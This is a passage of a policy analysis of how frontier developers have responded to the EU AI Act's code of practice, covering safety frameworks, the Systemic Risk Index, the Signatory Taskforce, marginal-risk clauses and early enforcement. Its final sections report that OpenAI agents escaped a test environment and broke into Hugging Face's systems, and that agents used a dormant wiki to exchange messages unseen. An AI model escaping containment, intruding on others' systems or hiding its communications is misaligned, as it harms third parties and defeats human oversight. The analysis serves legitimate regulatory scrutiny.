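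Meta has continued to release models in the EU. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a document the Act requires from every provider of a general-purpose model, gives 8 April 2026 as the date Meta placed its Muse Spark model on the EU market. Muse Spark therefore had to comply with the Act from release, whereas Meta has until August 2027 to bring its older Llama models into compliance. One of these, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is at almost four times the threshold for systemic risk.

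Meta does not give Muse Spark's training compute in the summary, but it reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. If Meta trained the model once on all of this data, the Commission's formula gives more than 10^25 operations for any model that uses at least 56 billion parameters per token:

6 × (56 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25

A sparse model could use fewer parameters per token and stay below the threshold. But Meta used synthetic data, and the compute for generating it may count towards the total. Muse Spark therefore probably has the extra duties for systemic risk, although the summary alone cannot prove it. Meta states that it collected data up to June 2026, two months after the release. This suggests Meta kept training the model, in which case any safety assessment from April may need updating.

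On the form, Meta answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the code. A provider must also explain how it respects website owners who reserve their rights against data mining. Meta refers readers to a web page about its crawlers and says elsewhere in the form that they are designed to respect standard web protocols. It does not name the main websites it crawled. Signatories of the copyright chapter make a more specific commitment to have their crawlers follow robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may visit on a website.

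Meta has its own safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or large-scale manipulation, both of which the code requires every signatory to assess. Article 55 does not list specific risks, so Meta could argue that its selection was reasonable. It would still have to persuade the AI Office that its models pose no systemic risk in the areas it left out.

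Meta does not object to every code under the Act. In July 2026, it agreed to sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), written by its head of public policy in Europe, links the decision to Meta's own labelling work, which dates from February 2024, and warns against a growing number of labels and further regulatory complexity. The code largely fits what Meta was already doing, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had said a year earlier of the general-purpose code and their own practices.

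### xAI and the option to sign one chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google also had doubts about the copyright rules but signed all three chapters.

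xAI therefore has to show in its own way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Transparency should not be very difficult. The code includes a standard form for model documentation, and a company that has not signed can provide the same information in another format. Copyright is harder, because xAI has to explain how its crawlers recognise opt-outs from data mining if it does not accept the code's method. It might, for instance, use a different technical standard from robots.txt, but it would need to show that website owners can rely on it.

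Dividing the code into separate chapters helped its safety side. A single text would have forced xAI to accept copyright rules it strongly opposed or reject the whole code. It might well have refused, leaving the AI Office without a promise of a Framework or Model Report from one of the main frontier developers. Copyright also has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a dispute over newspaper articles in training data is a poor reason for a company to stay out of rules on biological weapons.

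Copyright holders have more reason to dislike the arrangement, because some companies would probably have accepted the copyright chapter if that had been the only way to get the benefits of the safety chapter. Authors and publishers can still rely on the Act and copyright law, but they cannot point to a promise by xAI to handle their complaints in a certain way.

A frontier developer could also do the reverse, signing the transparency and copyright chapters and refusing the safety chapter. It would gain some goodwill while avoiding the most demanding commitments. No company on the current list has done so. The Commission should make any such choice as visible as it has made xAI's, because the public might otherwise assume that the company had accepted the whole code.

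### Chinese developers and the European letter

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are absent from the European Commission's list. The Act still applies to any models they place on the EU market.

The Safety and Security chapter may not have been relevant to all Chinese developers in July 2025. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold, so DeepSeek could have considered the chapter irrelevant to V3. The chapter becomes more relevant as Chinese developers train larger models.

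Chinese companies may also have seen less benefit in signing. A company that publishes its weights can reach European users without much of a business in Europe, so the trust of EU officials matters less to it. It might also hesitate to send unredacted safety reports to a foreign authority. These motives are guesses. But if Chinese models with systemic risk spread widely in Europe, the AI Office will have to ask for information that signatories have promised to volunteer. Virkkunen has confirmed that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's questions.

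Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP were among the European companies that signed the "Stop the Clock" letter calling for a delay, according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. These companies mostly use AI or build it into products, so they had at least as much reason to worry about the Act's rules for high-risk systems as about the code. Their support for a delay does not show that they shared Meta's view of the safety chapter.

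The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral was among the European companies whose letter asked for a two-year delay to the Act, and that the Commission refused. Mistral was also the first leading developer to commit to the code. A company can want the law to start later and still prefer a known way of complying once it does. Kaplan used the letter to support his refusal, but Mistral's decision shows that the concerns behind it did not have to lead a company to reject the code.

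### The incentives to sign

The main official incentive to sign is the European Commission's promise of easier supervision. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published on the same day as the first list of signatories, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

There is little evidence yet for either benefit. The Commission sent its first requests under the Act to the signatories OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to companies that had not signed, so signing does not exempt a company from questions. On copyright, the AI Office questioned providers that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In that case, a company's conduct mattered more than whether it had signed.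 Signatories may still face fewer or easier questions over time. The promise of smaller fines is harder to check, because outsiders would need to know what the fine would have been without the signature.

The AI Office also gave early signatories some leniency. It recognised that measures such as stronger cybersecurity would take time, and said it would not necessarily treat unfinished work as a broken commitment. It would treat these companies as acting in good faith and help them. The promise was more useful in August 2025, when the code was three weeks old, than it is to a company that signs now. Signatories also meet in the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which gives them a regular opportunity to influence how the code is applied.

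The costs are similarly hard to measure. According to Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025), the European office of CCIA, a technology industry association, said that the code "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". CCIA's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, and Amazon and Google signed anyway. The burden was evidently not too heavy for them, but large companies can absorb compliance costs that would be serious for a small developer.

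Signing requires less new work from companies that already do similar safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the code resembled what they already did, which probably made their decision easier. But existing safety work does not explain every choice, because Meta also had a safety framework in July 2025 and refused. A preference for open models does not explain Meta's refusal either, since Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and signed.

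Politics may explain more. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company that hoped Washington would get the EU to weaken its rules had a reason to refuse, while one that expected the rules to last had a reason to cooperate. Kaplan's post fits the first strategy, because he criticised Europe's whole approach to AI and supported a campaign to delay the Act. But this is an inference, and most of the large American developers signed despite their government's objections.

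Signatories are free to leave the code, which makes signing less risky for a company but also makes its promise less valuable to the public. A developer could sign, benefit from good relations and withdraw when a commitment became inconvenient. Withdrawing would attract attention, and the developer would then have to show the AI Office how it complied without the code. The AI Office also has to review the code at least every two years, and if it updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign again. A company that regrets signing could then let its commitment lapse without formally withdrawing, and Meta and the Chinese developers would have another chance to join.

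## The first year of use, August 2025 to July 2026

The developers that signed the Safety and Security chapter had a year to apply it before the Commission could fine anyone. During that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a new document for regulators, and Google DeepMind revised its safety policy twice. Signatories also met the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce to discuss what some of the chapter's vaguer measures require.

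### New documents on top of older policies

Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of its safety work in Europe. Most of the work it describes is older than the code, including OpenAI's network of outside testers and its system cards, which are reports published with major models.

The main addition is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws, including the code. It is the public summary of the full Framework that the code requires. OpenAI announced it on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began to apply, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

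Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy and published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework assesses all four risks that the code specifies.

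Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, reports that the company added a section on governance and a stricter security standard for misuse risks. The standard covers insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which is close to the code's minimum Security Goal. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also refers to risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term used in the Act. These similarities suggest, but do not prove, that EU rules influenced the revision.

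California's law makes the code's influence harder to isolate. OpenAI wrote one document for both sets of rules. The document's definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its definition of loss of control combines the code's language about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's list of crimes that a model might commit by itself.

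Companies' treatment of harmful manipulation is the best evidence that the code itself had an effect, because California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves manipulation out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but a year later its new document had a separate section on manipulation. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reported that Google DeepMind added a capability level for manipulation in September 2025. The company may have planned this before the code appeared.

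Much of the rest would probably have existed without the code. In the month the code came out, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched its safety measures to practices companies already had. The code's clearest contribution in the first year was to add a neglected risk and give companies a reason to collect scattered policies in one place.

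### How the Frameworks compare with the code

The code requires measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. The table compares the public policies of three signatories with METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), which is based on the final code.

| Specified risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | METR's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | A critical capability level | Assessed, with no threshold in the scaling policy | One tier |
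| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three tiers, mainly on biology and chemistry | A critical capability level | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | One tier, for chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, partly exploratory | Levels for misalignment and AI research | Thresholds for misaligned AI and automated research | Two tiers, for AI research and sabotage |
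| Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | A critical capability level | Assessed, with no threshold in the scaling policy | A placeholder |

OpenAI's tiers are often hard to measure from outside. A model reaches the second cyber tier if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The third tier covers models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. METR ties its cyber tier to a test result, a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

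Two evaluators who ran METR's test would probably get similar results, but they could disagree about whether a target was reasonably hardened. OpenAI writes that it decides in advance which test scores may indicate a new tier, but it does not publish those scores.

METR also lists safeguards for each tier, as the code requires. Before releasing a model at METR's cyber tier, a developer would have to check the identity of anyone using the model's advanced hacking abilities. At the weapons tier, testers would have to spend thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the model's safeguards generally, without finding one. OpenAI's summary describes its safeguards only in general terms, so a reader cannot tell what the company must do when a model moves up a tier, even though the main reason for having tiers is to set those requirements.

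OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a political message can be harmless on its own but harmful when a thousand fake accounts send versions of it, and only usage data would reveal the pattern. But the code requires risk tiers for manipulation and an assessment before release. METR left its own manipulation tier blank, so OpenAI was not alone in lacking a good measure.

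METR's sample includes freedom of expression, economic security and concentration of power in its search for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. OpenAI's public summary lists only those four, so the chairs' compromise on fundamental rights has not added a category to it.

OpenAI publishes no forecast of when its models will reach higher tiers, although the code requires one in the full Framework. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations meant to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025 called for informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round of testing. Both methods help a company react in time, but neither produces a date that the AI Office could later compare with what happened.

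The companies' commitments on outside evaluation are weaker than the code's requirements. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the code requires independent evaluation unless an exception applies. OpenAI does work with outside testers, including government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, so its practice seems stronger than its written commitment. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to consult outside experts on its assessments, which is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's but still less than an independent test for each risk. The review of Google DeepMind's policy concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

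OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk in the EU to the board of its Irish subsidiary. This formally gives the company the board-level overseer that the code recommends, but its American parent develops the models. The summary does not state whether the Irish directors can stop a release or how they would learn of a problem in San Francisco. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer before the code. Google DeepMind's new governance section is "thin", according to the review.

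OpenAI's coverage of internal use is also narrow. OpenAI applies its process to models it has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. The code's test of acceptable risk also applies to use by a company's own staff. An unreleased model could help an employee plan a cyberattack, and OpenAI's wording does not clearly cover this risk.

### How outsiders have scored the companies

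The most detailed independent scores come from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

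These scores do not measure compliance with the code. SaferAI adapted its criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the companies published their policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, mostly for purposes other than EU law. A company could also meet one of the code's measures and still score low, because the code leaves many choices to the company. Both the highest and the lowest scorer signed the code, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to the quality of its policy.

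SaferAI estimates that a hypothetical company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median. That score is a better guide to what the AI Office could demand now. The code requires the state of the art in much of the assessment, so a signatory would struggle to explain why it cannot do what a competitor already does. The remaining 46 per cent is harder to demand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have no stable consensus on many of the methods and that emerging AI practices often conflict with established risk management. Marta Ziosi was one of the vice-chairs who wrote the code's safety chapter.

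Another approach is to compare policies with the code measure by measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the non-profit's wider review of AI companies, did this for individual developers in November 2025. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies it used dated from April and May 2025, before the code was final, so in the first months outsiders were often comparing the code with policies that had not been written to satisfy it.

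All such assessments also depend on what companies publish. OpenAI's summary of its Framework omits forecasts, numerical thresholds and safeguards for each tier. The full Framework may contain them, and the company may have had good reasons to leave them out of the summary, but outside reviewers cannot tell. They also cannot tell what the full Model Reports contain, because only the AI Office receives them. System cards contain many test results, but outsiders generally cannot check the random samples, the size of the safety margin or the company's reasons for judging a risk acceptable.

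This harms careful companies as well as the public, because a developer with an excellent confidential report may get the same low score as one with a poor report. The AI Office could help without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many Frameworks contain each required element. If only three of seven contained a forecast, for example, outsiders would know that the problem lay in company practice and not just in the summaries.

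### The Systemic Risk Index

Some researchers avoid the problem of confidential documents by testing the models directly. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public website that scores models on the code's four specified risks. The team ran 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 existing benchmarks.

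The researchers first give a model each item as published, but leave the result out of the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. They then ask again in four altered forms, for example with different wording or tone. Finally, they place the request in an invented work setting, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to complete a task. A higher score means safer behaviour.

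Users of the website can switch from a model's average result to its worst result on each item, which lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points. The worst result is often more relevant to misuse, since an attacker whose first request fails can simply rephrase it. Users can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability on a separate index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. If two models both have a safety score of 80, but one has a capability of 50 and the other 20, they tie at w = 0. At w = 0.5, the more capable model falls to about 63, while the other stays at 80. The formula reflects the idea that the same bad behaviour is more dangerous in a stronger model.

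| Provider | Overall score in the paper | Signed the safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | Yes |
| xAI | 59.6 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | No |
| Google | 50.9 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | No |
| Meta | 33.9 | No |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | No |
| Mistral | 17.9 | Yes |

The three highest scorers signed the chapter, but so did the lowest, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has not signed, scored higher than Google. Seven of the nine providers scored lower on manipulation than on the other three areas. This is consistent with the lack of attention to manipulation in company policies, although the measurements for this risk are the least certain. A human rater checked a sample of the altered items and found that 83 per cent still tested the original harm, with the lowest share for manipulation.

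Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded many of the answers. Those companies also came first and second, which might suggest bias. Emmerson and colleagues found that the models agreed with human graders about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This makes a large bias less likely, but it would be better to add a grader from a company the index does not rate.

The index mainly measures how models respond to harmful requests, while the code's tiers are based on what a model can do, including with its safeguards removed. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon would score well on the index, but it could still be in the highest tier and need strong protection against theft. The researchers state that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score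 represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. A journalist or official could easily mistake a B+ for proof of compliance.

### What the Signatory Taskforce discussed in 2026

According to the European Commission, the signatories set up the Taskforce to help apply the code coherently. A published document, the Vademecum, contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. The Taskforce discussed the safety chapter at its third and fourth meetings, on 27 March and 17 July 2026.

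In March, the participants considered how to forecast when models will reach higher risk tiers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one idea was to combine companies' estimates into a regularly updated industry-wide forecast. This could show whether one company is far more optimistic than its competitors. It would also let companies share estimates without revealing their release plans, provided that a neutral party, such as the AI Office, collected the figures.

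A joint forecast needs a common definition of what the companies are forecasting. If OpenAI predicts when a model will automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and another company predicts when a model will solve eight-hour hacking challenges, the average of the two dates means very little. The companies would have to agree on at least one shared tier for each risk, which would also make it easier to compare the limits they set for themselves.

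The participants also discussed how to write realistic scenarios for harmful manipulation involving chatbots, other applications or AI-generated content that spreads widely. The tests differ by scenario. For a chatbot, evaluators might measure whether long conversations change people's political views. For content that spreads widely, they might measure how much it costs to have a model write thousands of messages for different audiences. The meeting did not produce a finished method, but it gave companies less reason to keep their work on the subject exploratory.

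In July, the AI Office explained how companies can use real-world usage data when they monitor a model after release. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026), a newsletter of the British trade association techUK, reports that the AI Office sees such data as complementing testing before release, not replacing it. Companies can also use the data at several stages of the risk assessment. If Marlow, the fictional developer, finds that many customers run its model unattended overnight, it should add unattended overnight use to its risk scenarios and test the model under those conditions.

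This view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's preference for handling manipulation after release. OpenAI could keep its monitoring, but it would also need to test models in some way before release. Monitoring is least useful for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot see how people use the copies.

### How a marginal-risk clause works

The July meeting also dealt with marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a competitor has already released a comparably risky model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains such a clause. It requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause does not appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is in the full version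 that the AI Office receives.

Marlow's test for cyber offence shows how a clause could operate:

1. Marlow's Framework allows a release only if attackers capture no more than two of 50 test networks with the safeguards switched on. Marlow 4 meets this limit with one network, partly because Marlow checks the identity of some customers.
2. Corvid, a fictional competitor, releases a model with weak safeguards. Attackers can use it to capture 20 networks.
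3. Marlow concludes that criminals will now use Corvid's model, so its own identity checks prevent few attacks and drive customers away.
4. Marlow invokes the clause and drops the checks. Attackers can now capture seven networks with Marlow 4, which would have been unacceptable before Corvid's release.

Marlow may be right that its looser safeguards add little to the harm that already exists, but the total still rises. Suppose Corvid's model leads to 100 successful attacks a year, and Marlow's looser safeguards add ten more. Without Corvid's model, they would have added 60. The total is now 110. If four more developers reason the same way and each adds ten, it reaches 150, although each calculated that it added little harm.

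Maiziere and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* both report that the AI Office accepts such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards. Maiziere warns techUK's members that this position is considerably narrower than some descriptions of the clause. The German outlet Digital Magazin also reports that a company would have to identify the competing model and document the checks it still performs, and that the AI Office has no final method for deciding whether the other model is less safe. These details are less certain because the other two accounts do not mention them.

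The main argument for allowing the clause is that a careful developer that keeps expensive safeguards may lose customers to a careless one, which would increase use of the less safe model. Digital Magazin notes that a single company can hardly maintain stricter standards alone in a global market. A second argument is that an accurate estimate of the harm from a model should take into account what criminals can already do without it.

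The accuracy argument supports Marlow lowering its estimate of harm in light of Corvid's release, but not raising its limit on how much harm is acceptable. OpenAI separates these questions in its biological and chemical tier for novices, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore cannot make OpenAI's model seem less capable.

Marlow would also find it hard to prove that Corvid's model is as dangerous as Marlow claims, because Corvid's full Model Report goes to the AI Office, not to competitors. Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to believe the worst about a competitor's safeguards. If Corvid sells its model in the EU, it has the same legal duties as Marlow, so the obvious response is for the AI Office to act against Corvid. Letting Marlow lower its standards would add a second unsafe model to the market.

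The case for an exception is strongest when a competitor has published dangerous weights that nobody can recall. Even then, Marlow should have to show the AI Office its evidence before relaxing a safeguard, and restore the safeguard if the circumstances change. The AI Office's restrictive reading seems right, but it needs a published procedure, because a company racing its competitors is a poor judge of whether its circumstances are exceptional.

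### Who can take part in these decisions

In 2025, the code and the guidelines explained the Act's short duties in more detail. The AI Office and the signatories are now adding further interpretation in Taskforce meetings, and the Commission is adding more through research reports, such as the one on responsibility for risk inside companies. These interpretations don't change the text of the code, but a company will probably rewrite its Framework if its regulator says that a clause applies only in exceptional circumstances.

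Far fewer people can influence this stage than could influence the drafting, because the Taskforce consists of signatories. Outsiders can contribute by invitation, as research organisations did in March when they presented work on forecasting and risk evaluation. Meta and the Chinese developers that have not signed have no seat, although the AI Office may later compare their methods with the code as the Taskforce interprets it. The hospitals and voters that the safeguards are supposed to protect have no seat either.

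Companies may speak more openly about failed tests in a small, closed meeting, and a thousand participants would add little to a question about combining forecasts. The results so far also do not suggest that the companies control the AI Office, whose position on marginal-risk clauses restricts them. But people outside the group learn of an interpretation only afterwards. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office published its report on the July meeting on 3 August, the day after its enforcement powers began.

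The AI Office could keep the discussions closed and still consult the public on their results. It consulted the public on the guidelines and could do the same for any Taskforce interpretation that affects how much risk a company may accept, starting with marginal-risk clauses. Formal guidance would also be easier to enforce, since a company could reasonably argue that a meeting summary is not guidance that signatories have agreed to follow.

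## Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask a developer for a safety document but could not punish it for refusing. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information, in two rounds of questions. The August questions closely followed the code. In November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests.

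### The powers in order of use

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers over model providers as a sequence that starts with requests for information and becomes more intrusive.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance | None beyond stating a purpose and legal basis |
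| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| Required measures | 93 | Tell the provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market | The step is necessary and appropriate |
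| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation.

Suppose Marlow, the fictional developer, reports that attackers captured only one of its 50 test networks with Marlow 4's safeguards switched on. If the AI Office found the supporting records inadequate, it could repeat the test. If attackers then captured nine networks, that would be well above Marlow's own limit of two and would probably justify an order to strengthen the safeguards. The Commission could restrict the model in the EU until Marlow complied.

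The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Mondaq links interviews to inspections of certain AI systems, which fall under a separate part of the Act, so it is unclear whether the Commission could require interviews in a case that concerned only a model.

The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool and expects them to continue after August. Researchers and civil society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission had a political reason for caution, because US President Donald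 Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a EUR 890 million fine for Google under another law.

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts took office in June 2026, can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a systemic risk. The AI Office can then evaluate the model without first finding that the information the company provided was insufficient.

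According to Verdict, when enforcement began the Commission opened a Complaint Tool and a Whistleblower Tool, and named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Companies that build on another company's model have their own channel, and Article 89(2) gives them the right to complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. Such a company may notice problems that the developer missed, because it sees how the model behaves in a real product. But it depends on the developer for access, so it may hesitate to complain.

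These channels are useful because developers do not always notice what their models do. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to TNW, outside researchers found this before OpenAI or the AI Office did.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who works for a firm that represents providers before the EU authorities. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

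It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq describes a similar distinction in the AI Act, but only for certain AI systems. It says that requests about general-purpose models are binding and that companies can be fined for ignoring them. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen announced in June that answering requests would become "mandatory" in August.

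The companies therefore probably had to answer, although a company could cite the word "simple" to contest a Commission fine for not replying. The question has not arisen so far. In November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in the Portuguese newspaper DN.

There were two sets of requests, one on safety and one on copyright and training data. The copyright set probably went to about 20 companies, the figure Virkkunen gave, according to TVN24, along with about ten for safety. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients in the copyright set alone, but the spokesman had earlier given that number for all the requests together. The AI Office asked the companies in the copyright set how they comply with EU copyright law and told them to supply the missing summaries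 of their training data.

### How the questions follow the code

The Commission has not published the letters. The fullest account of the safety questions is Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv. The questions match parts of the Safety and Security chapter:

| Subject of the questions | Where the code covers it | Nearest words in Article 55(1) |
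|---|---|---|
| Protecting models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 | "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
| Access for outside evaluators, and what the company did about their recommendations | Commitment 3, Appendix 3 and the Model Report | "perform model evaluation" |
| Monitoring how people use the model after release | Commitment 3 | "assess and mitigate" |

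The reference to theft by AI systems is particularly close to the code. The code's chairs counted models that copy their own weights among the insiders a company must defend against, a danger that Article 55 does not mention.

The Commission went further than the wording of the Act on outside evaluation. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges a company with a very capable model to have external experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Signatories of the code have promised this, with exceptions, but Article 55 does not require external testers. The Commission can reasonably argue that a frontier developer cannot test its model properly without them. Against a company that had not signed, however, it would have to prove this rather than cite the code as law.

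TVN24 reports that the AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen explained that testing these models takes highly skilled people and enough time. The guidance could matter more than the questions, because signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act. But if only the recipients have it, evaluators and smaller developers cannot tell what standard the AI Office is applying.

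### Whether signatories got easier treatment

The signatories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that received the August requests, according to krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit*. Several Chinese companies, which have not signed the code, also received binding requests, the German news agency dpa reports in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

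Previous contact with the AI Office seems to have mattered more. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. The copyright requests likewise went to companies that had stayed out of such talks. Signing may help indirectly, since signatories meet the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, but companies that have not signed can also talk to officials.

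Outsiders cannot check whether signatories and non-signatories received the same safety questions. Mätzler's account suggests that the AI Office holds both to the same standard, since it expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. That is stricter than the Act, which lets a non-signatory depart from the chapters if its own methods are adequate. However, this is only one lawyer's summary, and the AI Office may put the point more carefully in its letters.

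### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the code

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, hundreds of agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found no effect on other models and datasets it hosts for customers.

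If the Act applied, this was probably a serious incident. The code's five-day reporting category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in to another company's working systems fits that description even if the damage was limited. OpenAI could argue that the harm was too small to trigger the Act's own reporting duty. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. But a company that has signed the code would find it hard to call such a breach trivial.

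The five days run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Counting from 20 July, the first report would have been due by 25 July. If OpenAI already had good reason to suspect its agents on 16 July, the deadline would have been 21 July. Both deadlines are inferences from the code, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly when the period began.

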